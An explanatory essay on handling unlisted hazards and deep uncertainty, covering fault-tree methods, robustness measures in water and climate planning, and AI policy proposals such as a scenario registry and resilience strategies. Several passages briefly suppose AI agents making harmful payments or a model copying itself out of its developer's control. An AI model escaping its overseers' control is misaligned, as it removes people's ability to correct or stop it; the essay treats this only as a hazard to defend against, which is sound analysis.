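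However, the ratio combines hazards that nobody had listed with hazards that people had listed but underrated. Both Shuttle accidents involved underrated hazards. Engineers knew before *Challenger* that the rubber seals in the boosters could fail in the cold, and knew before *Columbia* that loose foam could damage the Shuttle. A generic defence might have helped in either case, but so might a better estimate of the known danger, followed by a targeted repair.

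The reactor figures are also based on only three accidents. If core melts happen at random at a constant rate, three in 15,080 reactor-years are consistent, at the 95% level, with a true rate from slightly below the study's prediction to almost 12 times it. The study was also about American reactors, while the count is worldwide.

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, put the unlisted hazards into the analysis itself. Engineers commonly draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. Everett and Dezfuli add a branch called "unknown failure causes", much as Kaplan and Garrick added a category called "other". They start with the total chance of failure, P_T, which they judge partly from the record of similar systems, and the chance of failure from known causes, P_K. If known and unknown causes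 are independent, the chance of failure from unknown causes is

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

If similar systems fail 30% of the time and known causes have a 10% chance of causing a failure, unknown causes have a chance of about 22%. An advantage of this approach is that a long run without failures can lower the estimate for unknown causes, while it would have little or no effect on the result of a standard analysis.

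The method depends on having similar systems to learn from. Everett and Dezfuli say that most engineered systems are "evolutionary, rather than revolutionary", so experts usually agree on a reasonable range for the total. For example, the failure rate of rockets has never dropped much below one launch in 200, so experts would doubt any claim that a new design fails less than once in 500 launches.

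The new branch also has nothing beneath it. Engineers can follow a known cause through the tree and see which valve or barrier would stop it, but they can't do this for "unknown failure causes". Everett and Dezfuli suggest adding such a branch to individual subsystems to show where surprises are most likely. That could help engineers decide where to put a generic defence, but it wouldn't show whether the defence would work, so the operator would still have to guess the losses in the last column of the table.

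### Short records and changing systems

Many operators have no recorded surprises from which to estimate the chance of one. Suppose an operator has gone ten years without an unlisted hazard, and the chance is the same every year. At the 95% level, that record rules out only a yearly chance above about 26%, and a two-year record would rule out much less. The targeted defence is best when the chance is below 8.5%, and the operator would need about 34 years without a surprise to show that it is. This calculation assumes that the operator would have noticed a surprise, but a slow leak of customers' records might have gone undetected.

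A long record may not help if conditions are changing. Epidemics have one of the longest records of any rare disaster. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, a conference presentation by Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), estimated that the yearly probability of an epidemic as intense as the Spanish influenza of 1918 to 1920 had varied between 0.27% and 1.75% since 1600. An average over four centuries could therefore be badly wrong for any one decade. It also estimated that environmental change could make extreme epidemics up to three times as likely in the coming decades, because new diseases are passing from animals to people more often.

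A system's record can also make it look more dangerous than it now is. Benjamin and colleagues found that the risk from all causes typically halved over a rocket's first 40 or so flights, because engineers removed each cause of failure as soon as it appeared. If a company keeps the same AI agent in its accounts system for years and fixes every fault it finds, a risk estimate based on the early logs will be too high. If the company instead replaces the underlying model every few months, the logs will come from agents it no longer uses, and the new one may fail in different ways.

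Such a company could try to borrow a ratio from Benjamin and colleagues. In their guidelines, the highest ratios are for new technology developed in a hurry by organisations that put cost or schedule ahead of safety. Some AI products probably fit that description, but the guidelines come mostly from spaceflight, and Benjamin and colleagues are cautious about applying them to other industries. The guidelines give the company a reason to suspect that its list of hazards is seriously incomplete, but the ratio of four is not an estimate for AI agents.

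In *Contending with uncertainty in conservation management decisions*, McCarthy cites Wintle and colleagues and writes that attempts to allow for surprises rely on "foreshadowing unforeseen events", which he calls a challenge. He doesn't think giving up probabilities avoids the difficulty, because ignorance of factors people haven't considered will hamper their decisions whether or not they use probabilities. If he is right, a company with a new agent needs to argue for a generic defence without relying on the rate of surprises.

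### Guarding the points that harm must pass through

One such argument starts from the harm instead of its causes. An AI agent might send money to the wrong person for countless reasons, but the money can leave only by certain routes. If engineers guard every route, they don't need to know why the agent made the payment.

Suppose the bank refuses any payment that would take the agent's daily total above $10,000, and staff check the accounts every week. The agent can then send at most $70,000 to the wrong people before someone has a chance to notice. This limit holds whatever the cause, so the company can put a figure on the damage an unlisted hazard could do with the defence in place, which it can't do from a count of past surprises.

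NASA adopted a measure of this kind after the loss of *Columbia*. A piece of foam had made a hole in the Shuttle's wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry. On later missions, NASA photographed the Shuttle's surface in orbit so that astronauts could repair serious damage before returning. NASA was worried about foam, but Benjamin and colleagues point out that the photographs could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids and orbital debris. They think a response to one known accident reduces unknown risks only if it is this general. Fixing only the foam would have prevented the same accident without protecting the wing from anything else.

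Ecologists who count animals also look for effects instead of causes. A count of hibernating bats will eventually fall if the bats are dying of a fungus, a pesticide or something no biologist has considered. But the count may not change noticeably until many bats have died.

This approach works best when people have built the system and can list the ways it can affect the outside world. A company can print out the accounts and permissions it has given its agent, but nobody can make such a list for a forest or the atmosphere.

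However, engineers can miss an exit as well as a cause. The agent might email a colleague a false change to a supplier's bank details, and the colleague might then make the payment from an account that the cap doesn't cover. Similarly, photographing the Shuttle in orbit would not have helped the crew of *Challenger*, whose accident began with a leaking seal during launch.

A guard may also work better against some causes than others. Staff who notice nine out of ten careless errors may miss most of the false invoices that an attacker has written to look genuine. If staff approval stopped 90% of wrong payments whatever the cause, it would also prevent about 90% of the loss from unlisted hazards, provided the payments were of similar size. But the company can't measure how well staff would do against a cause it hasn't thought of.

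The bank's cap is less vulnerable to this problem, because the bank compares a total with a limit and doesn't judge whether a payment looks right. The cap could still be defeated if something changed the limit, for example if an attacker stole a manager's password and raised it. The company therefore needs to keep control of the cap separate from everything the agent can reach. That separation is easier to check than a claim to have listed every reason for a wrong payment.

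### Measures that are cheap and do no harm

Another argument is that some measures cost so little that almost any chance of an unlisted hazard would justify them. Suppose the operator has chosen the targeted defence and can add a measure that costs $100,000 a year. The measure would reduce the loss from an unlisted hazard from $100 million to $90 million and have no other effect. Adding it lowers the expected loss, including the measure's cost, if the annual chance of an unlisted hazard is above 1%. If the measure were free, it would help when an unlisted hazard occurred and do no harm otherwise, so the operator could justify it without estimating a probability.

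Sometimes the amount of work each outcome would take is enough to settle a harder choice. McCarthy describes a manager who is looking for an invasive plant and can accept a total of six hours' work. Removing the plant takes three hours if the search finds it, but dealing with it later takes ten if it doesn't. The manager should search for three hours, however likely the plant is to be there and however hard it is to spot. A shorter search would be more likely to miss the plant, and a longer one would leave too little time to remove it.

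McCarthy warns that such cases are far from universal, and that the assumed probabilities strongly affect most decisions. The manager in his example also knows which plant to look for. The manager can apply the rule without a probability, but must still list the hazard.

Wintle and colleagues suggest some cheap ways to find more surprises. Agencies never analyse much of the monitoring data they collect, but they could publish it for others to search, which costs little compared with a new survey. But publishing the exact locations of rare animals could help poachers, so an agency should check for possible harm before it publishes.

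The argument is weakest on harm, because people check whether a measure could cause harm using the same incomplete list of hazards. In their formula, Wintle and colleagues assume that spending more on monitoring never makes things worse. That is fairly safe for counting bats, but less so for changing a machine. NASA stopped using Freon when applying foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank, to comply with a federal directive. Benjamin and colleagues report that this unexpectedly led to many more debris strikes, and that the chance of losing the crew rose by about 80%. The directive was not a generic defence, but the case shows that a change with a good purpose can create an unlisted hazard.

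A critic could add that for every unlisted hazard a measure would reduce, there may be another it would make worse. If the two were equally likely and equally serious, even a free measure would have no expected benefit. The operator therefore needs a reason to think the measure is more likely to help than to harm, and knowing how it works can provide one. For example, a cap on payments limits every loss that passes through the bank, and causes harm only when the company urgently needs to pay more than the cap allows.

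People can also discover a measure's harms by using it, but they learn more slowly if it rarely operates. If staff approval delays urgent payments, the company will hear about it within days. An emergency shutdown switch for the agent may go unused for years, so the company might learn only in a real emergency that stopping the agent halfway through the payroll leaves half the staff unpaid. Regular drills would reveal this sooner, though they add to the cost.

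If the company adds ten one-minute checks to each of the agent's 40 daily changes, staff will spend almost seven hours a day on them and may begin to skim. A cap enforced by the bank takes no staff time on an ordinary day. The company can try the cap for a month, count the legitimate payments it blocks, and raise it if there are too many.

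## Do the methods give the same advice on the same problem?

A city can't try out a desalination plant for a month and then change it, so its planners have to compare plans before they build anything, and the method they use may determine which plan they choose. Several research teams have applied two or more methods to the same problem to see how much the choice of method matters. The recommendations were nearly the same in some cases, but in others one measure of robustness almost reversed the ranking produced by another.

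### Emissions and an uncertain climate threshold

Some harms occur suddenly once a system passes a threshold. A lake may absorb fertiliser for years with little change and then turn green with algae, and nobody knows beforehand how much it can take. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, used a simple computer simulation to compare methods for making decisions when the threshold is unknown, including expected utility, the precautionary principle and robust decision making. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, report that all three gave similar results in that study, although some approaches may suit particular audiences or circumstances better.

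Such agreement can arise when one possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. Suppose a town would gain $5 million by releasing more waste into a lake, but would lose $100 million if the release took the lake past its threshold. Holding back has the better worst case, with no gain rather than a net loss of $95 million. It also has the smaller maximum regret, $5 million rather than $95 million, and the higher expected value if the chance of crossing the threshold is above 5%. The three rules therefore disagree only if the town is fairly sure that the release is safe. Their agreement here is weak evidence that they would agree on a problem where the possible gains and losses were closer in size.

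Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, compared info-gap theory with RDM by using each to evaluate several greenhouse gas emissions paths. They allowed for a possible climate threshold and for people to learn about it over time. Sniedovich's review of a 2011 draft describes the set-up. The team started from DICE-07, a widely used model of the climate and the world economy. They added a possible collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation, which would be costly and would begin if carbon dioxide passed an uncertain level. They tested four strategies in 2,662 futures, each with a different combination of values for four uncertain quantities.

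Hall and colleagues found that the two methods led to "similar but not identical policy recommendations". They also identified three differences between the methods:

- **The order of the analysis.** Info-gap analysts start from one estimate, and RDM analysts start from many futures.
- **The treatment of losses and gains.** Info-gap theory has a separate measure for windfalls. If RDM analysts use regret, a missed gain counts in the same way as a loss.
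- **The use of imprecise probabilities.** Info-gap analysts can treat an estimated distribution as uncertain from the start, while RDM analysts often leave probabilities until the end.

The methods can give different advice solely because they treat gains differently. A cautious strategy that always meets the requirement but misses large gains in many futures has high info-gap robustness but also high regret.

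One team applied both methods to the same model and the same four strategies, so the agreement is less impressive than if separate teams had reached it. The draft also said that neither method gives a strict ranking, and that both summarise trade-offs for decision-makers to judge. Sniedovich objected that Ben-Haim tells users to choose the most robust option. Sniedovich is right, but how the options rank depends on the requirement. Somebody has to choose that requirement, and if the same people chose it for both methods, their judgement may explain part of the agreement.

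Sniedovich also complained that, with only 2,662 futures, the team could have tested each strategy in all of them instead of searching outwards from an estimate. He added that he couldn't check the results because the draft did not specify how the model scored each strategy. Hall told him that a computer program described elsewhere had produced the scores.

The program came from *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012), which compared expected utility with two rules from finance that give more weight to the worst outcomes. Under those two rules, the strategies spent more on cutting emissions in the near term, and better information about the climate was worth more. People who share a climate model can therefore still disagree about how much to spend now if they give different weight to the worst outcomes.

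### Water plans for London and North Carolina

*Selecting Portfolios of Water Supply and Demand Management Strategies Under Uncertainty* (Matrosov, Padula and Harou, 2013) compares economic optimisation and RDM as ways to choose a mix of new water supplies and measures to reduce demand for the Thames system, which supplies London.

The decision procedure can affect the choice even when everyone measures success in the same way. Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014) illustrate this in a World Bank paper, *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, with a health service that can vaccinate children in mobile or central clinics and wants the lowest cost per vaccination. Its planners could first agree on where people live and what travel costs, then choose the cheaper type of clinic. Or they could calculate the cost under many assumptions and choose the type that is cheaper over the widest range. If mobile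 clinics are cheaper under the agreed assumptions but more expensive under most of the others, the first procedure leads to mobile clinics and the second to central ones.

*How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) examines four such choices that analysts make: how to find the options, which futures to test, how to measure robustness and how to identify the uncertainties that matter most. The team varied these choices for water utilities in the Research Triangle, a group of cities in North Carolina, and got substantially different plans.

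*Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change* (Reed and Herman, 2016) describes the case in more detail. Each utility had to decide when to restrict water use, when to buy water from its neighbours, and how much revenue to put into savings and insurance against the cost of a drought. The utilities wanted reservoirs to stay above 20% full in more than 99% of years, and restrictions in fewer than 20% of years. They also set a limit on financial losses in the worst 1% of scenarios.

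The researchers compared two measures based on regret with two based on satisficing. Only the satisficing measure that checked several requirements together led to a plan that met all the utilities' requirements. This is a good reason for the utilities to use that measure, but it doesn't show that the measure is better in general. The researchers had built the requirements into it, so it had an advantage in a test of whether plans met them.

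Their other findings don't have this problem. The utilities' existing policy of using restrictions alone could not deliver the performance they wanted. The utilities also needed water transfers and financial protection. An analyst who compared only different levels of restriction would have ranked a set of inadequate plans, whatever the measure. Demand growth also affected success more than rainfall and river flow did. An analyst who varied only the climate, assuming it was the main uncertainty, could have missed the conditions most likely to make a plan fail.

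### How often ten measures agree

McPhail and colleagues offer the most detailed account of why measures of robustness disagree. They collected eleven measures and showed that analysts can calculate each of them in three steps:

1. They express each result as it stands, as a regret, or as a pass or fail against a requirement.
2. They select the futures to use, such as the worst one, the best one or all of them.
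3. They combine the selected results into one number, for example by averaging them or measuring how much they vary.

Maximin needs no third step, because the analyst has selected only one result.

The researchers then compared measures on three water systems. For Adelaide in Australia, they tested how reliably each of 72 plans for building desalination plants, stormwater schemes and rainwater tanks would meet demand in 125 scenarios. For Lake Como in Italy, they tested 19 policies for releasing water in 28 climate scenarios, with separate results for flooding and irrigation. For the Waas, a hypothetical river based on part of the Rhine delta, they tested 11 flood plans in 3,000 scenarios and measured damage and deaths.

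For each pair of measures, they calculated the percentage of plan pairs that both ranked in the same order. 100% means the two rankings are identical, and 0% means one is the reverse of the other. Two unrelated rankings without ties would agree on about half the pairs.

| Measures compared | Adelaide supply | Como flooding | Como irrigation | Waas damage | Waas deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
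| Maximin and average | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Maximin and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Minimax regret and shortfall from median | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |

The average and minimax regret agreed on at least 89% of pairs in every case, although the average uses all the futures and minimax regret uses only each plan's largest regret. Even maximin and the best case, which use opposite ends of the range, agreed on most pairs for the Waas. If one plan does better than another in nearly every future, the analyst's choice among those futures makes little difference.

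Maximin agreed much less with the average in Adelaide because many plans had zero reliability in their worst scenario. Maximin ranked those plans equally, even though their averages differed.

The score of 6% for irrigation at Lake Como means that the two measures put only about ten of the 171 pairs of policies in the same order, which is close to a complete reversal. The "shortfall from median" measure, which McPhail and colleagues call undesirable deviations, adds up how far a policy's worse results fall below its own median, while minimax regret compares each policy with the best available one. McPhail and colleagues think the shortfall measure was sensitive to how unevenly a loss of snow would affect the different policies.

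A shortfall measure can rank a consistently bad plan above a better one. In the operator's loss table, the generic defence loses 6, 30, 40 or 45 million, depending on the state. Its median loss is 35 million, and its two worse results exceed that by 5 and 10 million, for a total of 15 million. A defence that lost 60 million in every state would have a total of zero, so it would count as more robust despite being worse in all four states. McPhail and colleagues write that all measures rank two options the same way if their relative performance is the same in every scenario. This is true of averages, worst cases and regret, but not of measures based only on how results vary.

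The third step, combining the results, had the most influence on whether two measures agreed. Measures that used an average, a sum or a single result usually agreed with one another but often disagreed with measures of the distribution's shape, such as how lopsided it was. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, compared five measures in designing a policy for Europe's energy transition. They recommend using several, and found it particularly useful to report the average and the spread separately, so that a decision-maker can see when a plan's results are consistent but poor.

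Two measures can rank most pairs of plans the same way and still favour different plans. The 72 Adelaide plans form 2,556 pairs, so even 95% agreement leaves about 130 pairs ranked differently, possibly including the two best plans. The published scores also leave out the share of futures that meet a requirement, the measure closest to robust satisficing in RDM. McPhail and colleagues excluded info-gap robustness from the start because it depends on conditions around one estimate, which they consider unsuitable for deep uncertainty. Their scores therefore don't show how often RDM and info-gap theory would agree. They report that a 2016 study by Roach and colleagues compared info-gap robustness with the share of acceptable futures, and found that the choice between them could greatly affect decision-makers' trade-offs.

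### The choices that change a ranking

The real studies varied several things at once. *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, a lecture from the university course CEVE 421/521, contains an example small enough that we can change one thing at a time. It gives the net benefit of three dikes, in millions of dollars, for three amounts of sea-level rise.

| Dike | Low rise | Medium rise | High rise |
|---|---|---|---|
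| Low | 9 | 2 | −6 |
| Medium | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| High | −2 | 3 | 8 |

The lecture's figures lead to the following choices, first with all three scenarios and then without the high rise.

| Measure | All scenarios | Without high rise |
|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | Medium | Medium |
| Smallest largest regret | Medium | Low |
| Highest average | High | Low |
| Benefit of at least 1 in most scenarios | Medium | Low and medium tie |
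| Benefit of at least 5 in most scenarios | Low and high tie | Low |

A planner who considers all three scenarios builds the medium dike when judging by the worst case and the high dike when judging by the average. The required benefit matters just as much. The medium dike provides at least 1 million in every scenario but never 5 million, so raising the requirement from 1 million to 5 million moves it from first place to last.

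Once the planner stops considering a high rise in sea level, minimizing regret and maximizing the worst absolute result favor different dikes. The medium dike then has a worst result of 3 million, compared with 2 million for the low dike, so it is the better choice on absolute results. But if the sea rises only a little, the medium dike earns 6 million less than the low one would have. The low dike never falls more than 2 million short of the best option, so a planner who wants to limit regret builds the low dike.

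The range of scenarios has the largest effect in this example. A planner who uses the average switches from the highest dike to the lowest after removing one column. If an analyst has already left out the high rise as implausible, much of the decision has been made before anyone discusses which measure to use.

The operator can test the case for a generic defence in the same way, by removing the unlisted hazard from the loss table. The generic defence is still the best choice under maximin. It also still has the lowest average loss, but only narrowly, at about 25.3 million against 25.7 million for the mixed defence. The mixed defence is still best under minimax regret, and the generic defence is still the only one that keeps every loss below 50 million. Listed hazard B is enough to produce all these results, so an operator with these figures could justify the generic defence without settling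 how to estimate the damage from an unlisted hazard. The operator would still need to defend the figures for hazard B and the choice of measure.

McPhail and colleagues suggest choosing the robustness measure to suit the decision. A city that must not run out of water has reason to use a pass-or-fail requirement, and one worried about building too much has reason to look at regret. The more serious a failure would be, the more attention McPhail and colleagues would give to extreme futures. This advice narrows the choice, but a city may worry about both shortages and waste. If the two measures favour different plans, its council has to decide which mistake would be worse.

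### Comparing advice with later events

Methods can agree and still give bad advice, because they may share a faulty model. Hall, Herman, McPhail and their colleagues all judged plans by their performance in simulated futures. A stronger test would compare each method's recommendation with what happened afterwards.

The Lake Como and Waas cases can't provide such a test, because the Lake Como scenarios cover 2096 to 2100 and the Waas is fictional. Adelaide is more promising, because the model describes the water system as it was in 2010. Researchers could compare the plans under the rainfall and demand that the city has had since then. But this would test the plans against only one history, and a plan that did well might have failed in a drier one.

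A fairer test would use many past decisions. Researchers could give each method only the information available at the time, record its recommendation, and then calculate how each option would have performed in the conditions that followed. They would have to fix the requirement and the range of futures before looking at the outcomes. Otherwise, someone who knew about a drought could choose a range that included it.

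Such a test would also need to include some disasters, because in uneventful decades the cheapest plan with the least protection would usually look best. If one decision in fifty led to a disaster, a sample of 20 decisions would have about a two-in-three chance of containing none.

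## What robustness arguments recommend for AI policy

The researchers who compared water plans had models of the rivers and reservoirs, so they could calculate how each plan would perform in a drought. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI will affect a whole society, so people who recommend robust AI policies have relied mostly on argument and small sets of scenarios. Several want governments and companies to spend more on generic defences, such as emergency plans and backup systems.

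### A registry of emergency plans

Frontier developers publish safety policies describing how they will test their models and which safeguards they will add as the models become more capable. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites RDM to argue that these policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what happens when prevention fails. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards, but each threshold applies only within one company and to one category of hazard. The thresholds don't cover, for example, a model that copies itself out of its developer's control and then fails to improve itself. Cloud providers, governments and rival developers have not agreed on what each would do in such a case.

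Mengesha accepts that prevention still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). The argument is about where extra effort would do the most good. Suppose a country faces a 10% chance of an AI accident that would cause $100 billion in damage. It can either reduce the chance to 9% or, for the same price, prepare an emergency response that would reduce the damage to $80 billion. On average, prevention would save $1 billion and the response $2 billion. But if earlier prevention had already brought the chance down to 1%, the response would save only $0.2 billion, and it would save nothing in a disaster that left nobody able to respond. The recommendation therefore assumes that serious accidents remain fairly likely despite prevention, and that society can recover from them.

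Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would choose a library of scenarios, and a public authority would maintain it. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps, such as a cloud provider planning to wait for a developer's instructions while the developer expects the provider to act first. New scenarios would come from drills and real incidents. To encourage good plans, the government could offer access to public computing power, or require a bond that a company would lose if it failed to act as promised.

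The registry is only partly a generic defence, because each plan is for a listed scenario. People who have drilled together may still cope better with an incident that resembles none of them, since they know whom to call and who can shut down what, provided there is enough time to make the calls.

Mengesha gives several reasons why companies invest too little in this kind of preparation:

- They profit from moving quickly, while much of the benefit of resilience goes to others.
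- Vague commitments leave them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.
- Clear triggers are expensive to design and maintain, and a false alarm damages their credibility.

Suppose an emergency response measure costs a developer $10 million and reduces expected losses by $50 million, of which only $4 million would fall on the developer. The developer will not buy it, although society would gain. This is a good argument for regulation or liability, but it applies equally to prevention, which also protects people who don't pay for it. It therefore supports more spending on safety without showing that the extra money should go to emergency response.

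Mengesha also cites experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which players could pay to avoid a shared disaster. When the players didn't know how much was needed to avoid it, cooperation collapsed. A registry would help developers learn one another's plans but not how close they were to a disaster, so it would remove only part of the uncertainty.

Companies could also file impressive plans they could not or did not intend to carry out, and officials could mistake a full registry for real preparation. Mengesha acknowledges both problems but thinks an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later. That is plausible for a small pilot scheme with regular drills, which would be cheap and would soon show whether the plans worked. It is less convincing for a system of bonds and regulatory rewards, which would be harder to reverse.

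### Resilience as a competitive advantage

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) advises governments and firms that want to get ahead to build resilience. Jackson expects AI to cause what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents. These happen in complicated systems when small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, too quickly for people to step in. If such accidents are frequent, a country that gets advanced AI second but suffers less damage from it could end up better off than the country that got it first.

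Jackson describes four futures in which AI brings large benefits, but the harm from accidents, misuse and social unrest ranges from minor to far greater than the benefits. For the two middle futures, in which harm and benefit nearly cancel out, Jackson sketches a case where the runner-up's costs are 5% lower than the winner's. The runner-up eventually overtakes the winner in both.

How soon this happens depends on the size of the costs, which the sketch leaves open. Suppose each country gains 100 a year from AI before costs, the winner starts five years earlier, and the runner-up suffers no harm while it waits. If AI costs the winner *C* a year, then after *t* years the winner has gained (100 − C)t and the runner-up (100 − 0.95C)(t − 5). The runner-up is ahead once

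t > 5(100 − 0.95C) / (0.05C)

| Winner's yearly costs | Winner's yearly net gain | Runner-up's yearly net gain | When the runner-up pulls ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | After 905 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | After 105 years |
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | After about 10 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Immediately |
| 200 | −100 | −90 | Immediately |

The runner-up can overcome a five-year lead within 30 years only if AI's costs use up at least 80% of its benefits. In the last two rows, the runner-up leads from the start only because it isn't yet losing money. Jackson points out that the winner's accidents may also harm a waiting country, which would delay or prevent the waiting country's lead.

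The comparison also omits the cost of resilience. Jackson mentions that backups are expensive to maintain but gives no figure. The cost matters because a 5% saving is worth 0.5 a year in the first row and 4.75 in the third, so a country that paid 2 a year for backup systems would lose money in the first case and come out ahead in the third. The 5% figure is also an assumption. A robustness analysis would vary it, because resilience measures that work well against small local failures may do little when failures spread across a whole economy.

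The case for Jackson's specific measures is stronger than the case for the 5% figure. Many of the measures are generic defences. Firms can limit which systems an agent can reach and how many orders it can place in an hour. Power companies can keep a way to run the grid without AI, and data centres can build a way to shut down one customer's system without cutting off everyone else's. Most of these measures work without anyone knowing who or what caused an incident, which is useful when investigators can't quickly tell an attack from a fault. Some would be worth having even if the feared AI accident never happened. Better biosecurity, for example, also protects people from natural epidemics. Jackson presents all this as an addition to prevention, not an argument against it.

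### Surviving a rival's lead

Other RAND researchers recommend resilience as a way to avoid war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry about an all-out race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Governments may race because they expect the first country with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

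The strategy draws on the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union made their nuclear rivalry more stable. Missile submarines, for instance, could survive a surprise attack and strike back, so neither side could expect to win by attacking first. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They want measures that would help avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and leave the government with more options afterwards, and do not aim to win the race or slow it.

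This strategy works only if a country can survive a period in which a rival has better AI. Jackson describes it as a hedge in case the benefits of AGI arrive slowly or unevenly, which would give a country that falls behind time to respond. If the first AGI enabled its owner to disable a rival's defences within days, resilience might not be enough. The strategy also mainly addresses conflict between states. A country could be well protected against a rival's AI and still lose control of its own, and a strategy that doesn't slow development gives researchers no extra time to prevent that.

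### Scenarios chosen by hand

Governments have begun to test AI policies against sets of scenarios. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, ranging from slow progress with limited disruption to AI that outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks. It does not assign them probabilities. Officials can ask how a policy would perform in each future and change it if it does badly.

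The Office built its first set in 2023 from five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. Each uncertainty had two extreme outcomes, giving 32 combinations. The team removed those it considered implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts voted for the final five. The 2026 set has six uncertainties, each on a five-point scale, giving 15,625 possible combinations.

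Five scenarios are enough for a useful workshop but too few to find out why a policy fails. The only scenario in which AI capabilities take off also has weak security and weak international cooperation. If a policy fails there, officials can't tell whether rapid progress or poor cooperation caused the failure. RDM analysts would separate the two by simulating rapid progress with good cooperation and slow progress with poor cooperation.

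The way people select scenarios can also favour certain policies. The European think tank CFG started from nine yes-or-no questions about AI, which give 512 combinations, then discarded many and grouped the rest into roughly ten types. It left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. CFG did this because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it considered these futures unlikely. The choice is a sensible way to draw attention to a danger, but if officials used the set to test a rule against misuse, the rule would look useful in every future with powerful downloadable models. Lempert, Popper and Bankes advised analysts to keep doubtful futures in the set.

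Crisis exercises have a similar bias. According to Rich Girven of RAND, a team there has run 52 two-hour exercises based on nine crises involving AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a robot insurgency scenario stressed the need to build resilience beforehand, including stronger infrastructure and a detailed response plan. Such exercises are good at revealing missing skills and unclear lines of authority. But they are poor evidence of how much to spend, because people who have just faced an imaginary crisis will naturally wish they had prepared for it, and they have not spent the same time on a future where an expensive backup system was never used.

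Industry has taken part in a simpler version of this work. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 workshop where 46 people, some from frontier developers, considered two very different economic futures and looked for actions worth taking in both. An action that passes this test doesn't depend on one forecast, but it may still depend on something the two futures have in common.

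### Attempts to build a model

Some people have wanted to replace these small sets of scenarios with computer simulations. *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, introduced the methods and claimed that deep uncertainty makes expected-utility reasoning "virtually useless". That is a stronger claim than the developers of RDM make, and they have used odds themselves.

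A sequel, *Rebooting AI Governance* (2023), proposed a model in which governments, companies, campaign groups and the public would react to one another. A search algorithm would look for combinations of policies, such as transparency rules and funding for safety research, that could not do better on one goal without doing worse on another. Analysts would then test those combinations in tens of thousands of futures. The essay outlined applications to fairness and existential risk, but described both as rough and preliminary and gave no results.

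In *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society*, Jonas, Echo and colleagues announced a related project to build a "policy simulation sandbox". Neither proposal appears to have led to a published analysis of a safety policy, and in 2026 people on the same forums were still looking for someone to build such a model.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a full RDM or info-gap analysis of an AI safety decision. The closest RDM study is about economics. In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) built a model that distinguishes automation that replaces workers from improvements to work that machines already do, and used it to examine thousands of futures, looking for policies that would support growth without making inequality worse. This shows that analysts can apply RDM to AI policy when they have a suitable model. Economists have long studied how automation affects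 wages and output, but analysts have much less research to draw on when modelling how a regulation would affect the chance of losing control of an AI system.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) simulates the safety decision of how much authority an organisation should give an AI system. The organisation updates its beliefs about the system as evidence arrives. In the simulations, it gave the system less authority when the system's behaviour deteriorated and more when the evidence became more reliable. But the method is Bayesian, so it relies on probabilities from the start, and the stress tests cover a few representative conditions instead of searching widely for failures.

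*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to work out how countries are likely to act in a race to AGI and when the risks could lead them to cooperate. The analysis relies on stated payoffs and does not test which policy would still work if those payoffs were wrong.

Writers on AI policy therefore appeal to robustness much more often than they carry out a robustness analysis. Mengesha and Jackson argue that preparation would be valuable in many futures, and they may be right, but neither put the recommendation through a test it could fail. The Californian water agency tested its plan this way and learned which conditions to prepare for.

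Analysts could learn from even a crude model of the registry by varying how fast an incident spreads, how many companies follow their plans, and how closely the incident resembles a filed scenario. They might find that the registry helps with incidents that last for days but not with those that are over in minutes, in which case the government could spend its money on automatic limits for the fast ones. The results would depend heavily on guesses about how people behave in a crisis, so analysts should use the model to look for the registry's weaknesses, not to calculate how much damage it would prevent.

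### General and specific measures on one budget

A measure that helps in every future can still be a poor use of money, so the case for it also needs a comparison with the alternatives. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government can afford either better screening of orders for synthetic DNA or a general emergency team for AI incidents. Screening would prevent 20% of an expected $1 billion loss from AI-assisted biological attacks, which is worth $200 million. The team would prevent 5% of the loss from any kind of incident. If listed hazards, including biological attacks, have an expected cost of $3 billion, the team is worth $150 million against them. It is the better choice only if unlisted hazards add more than $1 billion to that expected cost.

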